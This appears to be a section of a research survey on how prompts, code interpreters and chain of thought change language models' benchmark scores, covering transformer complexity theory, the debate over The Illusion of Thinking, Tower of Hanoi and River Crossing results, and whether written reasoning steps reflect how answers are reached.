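A with-tools score doesn't show how much the model used the tools either. In the TRICE experiments, two other models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 with Python available, but GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%.

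The Codex experiments with PAL controlled more variables than comparisons of scores with and without tools, where the two scores may share only the model and the questions. To isolate the effect of programs, an evaluator could offer a Python interpreter as the only tool, set the same total token limit with and without the interpreter, and report the number of calls to it. A third condition that allows only one call would show how much of the gain comes from running code repeatedly.

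## What a difference in scores says about reasoning ability

Codex scored 19.7% on GSM8K with direct answers, 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% with programs, although its weights were the same each time. None of these figures can simply be equated with the model's reasoning ability. Some of the conclusions people draw about ability from such scores are much safer than others.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

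If a model answers many new questions correctly under some prompt, it can answer questions of that kind, as long as guessing and memorised answers can't explain the score. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a different prompt might have worked. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on GSM8K with direct answers and 95.8% with a chain of thought, so anyone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated it. Even the 58.8% is best read as a lower bound on its ability to answer directly, like the direct-answering horizon in *Think Fast*.

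*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three explanations for a similar failure, in which a model identifies what other people believe but doesn't act on it. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unless prompted, or it may represent the right information internally without connecting it to its choice of action. If a hint in the prompt fixes the failure, the second explanation becomes more likely.

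With direct answering, a fourth possibility is that the model has a suitable method but cannot finish the work in the fixed amount of computation it does before its answer. Researchers have studied this limit mathematically.

### What a transformer can compute without written steps

Theorists compare transformers with a class of circuits called TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines these as circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose width can grow polynomially with the length of the input, but whose number of layers must stay below a fixed bound. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

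Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a list describes a long series of swaps. Following the ball is easy, but its position after each swap depends on its position before it. Complexity theorists believe that no family of TC⁰ circuits can track the ball for lists of every length. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap only has to make one small update at a time.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much power the written steps add. The table combines their results with two from later surveys. In it, $n$ is the length of the input.

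| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems solvable with very little memory (the class L), which is not far beyond TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Any task that needs a fixed amount of memory, such as following the ball, and possibly some harder ones |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |
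| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

These theorems are about an idealised model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes that Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of digits grow with the logarithm of the input length.

The step from "inside TC⁰" to "cannot follow the ball" also needs the unproved assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. *Let Me Think!* therefore describes the result only as evidence that transformers can't directly determine whether two points in a network are connected. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discusses some limits that don't need such assumptions and depend instead on a model's numerical precision and the size of its attention mechanism.

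We can conclude little about an individual benchmark question from either kind of theorem. The results in the table apply as inputs grow without limit, while a GSM8K question may need only four calculations, which could fit into a model with dozens of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that they studied what transformers can express, not what transformers can learn. A transformer can't learn what it can't express, but training may fail to find a solution that the transformer could express.

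*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes a 2021 experiment that is closer to the benchmarks. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on GSM8K after training on worked solutions, and 5.2% after training to answer directly. An unfamiliar format can't explain the low direct score, since the model had been trained to use it. But the model was weak by today's standards, and the result doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's 37-point gap has the same cause.

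The theory gives reason to expect a model to fail on long enough problems when it answers directly, whatever the prompt, but no reason to expect the same model to fail when it can write out the steps.

### Sharing the credit with an interpreter

When a model generates a program, an interpreter runs it, so a high score is weaker evidence of the model's reasoning than a success without that help would be. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, that access to tools raises a model's benchmark scores without improving its reasoning. They compare this to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands integration.

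The usual reply is that setting up the problem is the reasoning, and the interpreter can't do that. Text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 used the same interpreter, so the 57-point gap between their PAL scores on GSM8K has to come from the models.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses a task where the plan stays the same and only the calculation grows. The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula made of many terms. Given the terms found so far and 32 new examples, it has to name which three of twelve variables make up the next term. To do this, it calculates what the known terms contribute to each example, subtracts that contribution, and looks for the three variables that explain what is left. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

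They tested two frontier models at high reasoning effort. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Known terms | Sol 5.6, no code | Sol 5.6, code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

The columns with code show that the models knew how to solve the problem, at least well enough to write down the method, although the columns without code might suggest on their own that they didn't.

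Koplow and colleagues also checked whether writing a program was enough without an interpreter. Two smaller Qwen3 reasoning models first solved a step with 31 known terms by writing and running code. The researchers left the successful program and its output in the prompt, then turned off the interpreter and gave the models the next step, so the models had to work through the program themselves. Their accuracy was 0.2% and 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and three more attempts didn't help.

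A program score is good evidence that a model can formulate a solution but poor evidence that it can carry one out. It may not be evidence of sound reasoning either. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 points while making the models' reasoning shallower and less coherent. Megagon's *Does using tools make AI less reliable at reasoning* reports that models without tools won comparisons of the reasoning alone up to 41.5% more often.

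A program that tests the first million whole numbers may find the right answer without giving any reason why the pattern continues. That is fine if the task is to find a number, but a proof would have to include the reason.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps describe how the model reached its answer. When a chain of thought raises accuracy, readers may naturally assume it is faithful.

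A gain in accuracy can't show that a model's written steps produced its answers. GPT-4o scored 58.8% on GSM8K with direct answers and 95.8% with chain-of-thought. These scores add up to 154.6%, so it must have solved at least 54.6% of the questions both ways. The model could therefore answer more than half of the questions it got right with chain-of-thought without writing any steps. On those questions, the steps may have produced the answer, or the model may have settled on the answer first and then written steps that lead to it.

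The remaining questions are better evidence, since something about the longer output made the difference. It may not have been the content of the steps, because filler tokens, which have no relevant content, also raise some models' scores.

A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. In the bakery problem, the model wrote that 132 loaves had been sold and answered 62. Suppose an experimenter changes the 132 to 142 and lets the model continue. If it answers 52, it is using the written number. If it still answers 62, it may not be using the number, or it may have corrected the mistake.

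There is evidence that a model can use the steps it writes to calculate its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) concludes that an important function of the steps is to store intermediate values, much as variables do in a program. The experiments show that this can happen, but they used only one small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and two synthetic tasks, which is too little to show that it usually does.

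Other experiments show that an answer can depend on something the text doesn't contain. In one by Baherwani and colleagues, Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code after reading filler. A list of animals helped it much more than a list of Fibonacci numbers. The researchers then kept the Fibonacci numbers in the text but replaced the model's internal states in roughly the first third of its 94 layers with those from the animal version. This recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. They caution that the copied states may only have steered later computation, without containing part of the solution.

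Boppana and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal states long before the written reasoning revealed it. In such cases, much of the chain of thought comes after the answer is in effect fixed. In a 2024 experiment, Deng and colleagues gradually removed the written steps during training, and the resulting model scored over 50% on GSM8K with no visible reasoning.

Written reasoning is most likely to be faithful on hard problems. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that models often have to write out their reasoning to solve these, even if they don't for simple ones. This fits the theory above, since a model has to write down some intermediate results when a calculation has too many dependent steps for one pass. Chain of thought added less than a point on CommonsenseQA, so there is little reason to think that the written steps produced the answers there.

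Reasoning steps that read well can also be wrong. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that written reasoning was not reliable evidence that a model had solved a puzzle correctly, so it recommends checking solutions with software.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025, and the debate that followed was largely about how to interpret the fact that the same model failed when it answered in text and succeeded when it wrote code.

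Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles whose size they could vary. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had to write out the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each one. They could reason at length, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models, but could not run code, so the test counts as chain-of-thought in this report.

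The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon dropped to nearly zero. Near that point they started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

In the most informative experiment, the prompt included the solution algorithm, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy didn't improve. This is strong evidence of a problem with execution, but it makes the broader conclusion harder to support, because the model may already have had a plan when it failed without being given the algorithm.

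### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen ran the experiments, and Claude Opus, a language model, did most of the writing. The abstract of the first version, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the Tower of Hanoi failures to token limits, which the solutions supposedly exceeded at the sizes where models failed.

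That was wrong. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the list alone exceeds 64,000 only at thirteen disks. The revised version concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early, since some had written that they would cut the list short. But stopping early would only leave the list incomplete, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40.

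Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original paper counted these cases as failures.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. That result holds for the models they tested. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) replicated the test using only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, or even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest case was five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

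### The same puzzles with programs

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 reached "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no scores and acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, provide the missing numbers, though with only five runs per condition. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1 on the Tower of Hanoi:

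| Condition | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks | 11 disks | 13 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists the moves | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Model writes code and runs it itself | 5/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Interpreter runs the code | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Three other models also solved every Hanoi puzzle with an interpreter, but without one they solved none with nine or more disks. The middle row matters most because it shows that reasoning in code made little difference unless an interpreter ran the code.

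These results show that the models could produce a correct general procedure, so not knowing the method doesn't explain their failure to list the moves. The models may not have worked out the method themselves, though, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and they have probably seen many solutions to it. Shojaee and colleagues gave this as one reason for not allowing tools.

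The other puzzles would be a better test of planning, but their results are hard to use. On Checker Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places, all four models scored zero even with an interpreter. A short search program can solve the smallest of these puzzles, so either every model failed to write one or the marking rejected correct output. DeepSeek-R1 also got credit for River Crossing puzzles that should have been impossible.

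Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describe individual cases in more detail. Without tools, o4-mini declared some solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved one with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, after simulating its first plan and finding an error. GPT-4o, given the same tool and puzzle, ran a faulty plan and didn't detect the error. The interpreter helped o4-mini, which used it to check its plan. Khan and colleagues give no success rates, so it is unclear how often either result would occur.

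### Why the list of moves goes wrong

Even if the models know the method, it is unclear why they fail at around eight disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position each time. It still failed at about eight disks, so long outputs can't be the whole explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a model made one move at a time and saw the result, but this didn't delay the collapse either.

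Khan and colleagues suggested that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.9999, it will complete the 8,191 moves for thirteen disks only about 44% of the time. To answer a related objection, that random sampling causes the errors, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It did slightly worse, failing at eight disks instead of nine. But this rules out only the randomness of sampling, since a model can also make mistakes at temperature 0.

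Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the idea of accumulating errors more carefully. They gave three reasoning models an explicit rule for each move and asked for the first $c$ moves with ten disks, labelled in random order to prevent memorised solutions. Accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew. It followed a curve they had derived by assuming that small errors in the attention mechanism build up until they tip the model into a wrong token:

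$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, $r$ reflects the rate of small errors, $q$ is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function. When $q = 2$, the formula simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. If $r = 0.0001$, accuracy would be 98% for $c = 50$ moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply without any change in how the model approaches the problem.

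The 44% figure rests on a simpler assumption, that the chance of error is constant and independent at each step, which did not fit their data well. Their own curve has two adjustable numbers for each model and prompt, so a good fit does not prove the mechanism. The curve also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until they made the model follow a fixed algorithm.

*LEAD* (2026) separates two kinds of error in o4-mini's solutions. On Checker Jumping, the model mostly chose the right move and then recorded the new position incorrectly. On the Tower of Hanoi, it mostly chose the wrong move. Those wrong moves could be slips in applying the right rule, even though they look like planning failures.
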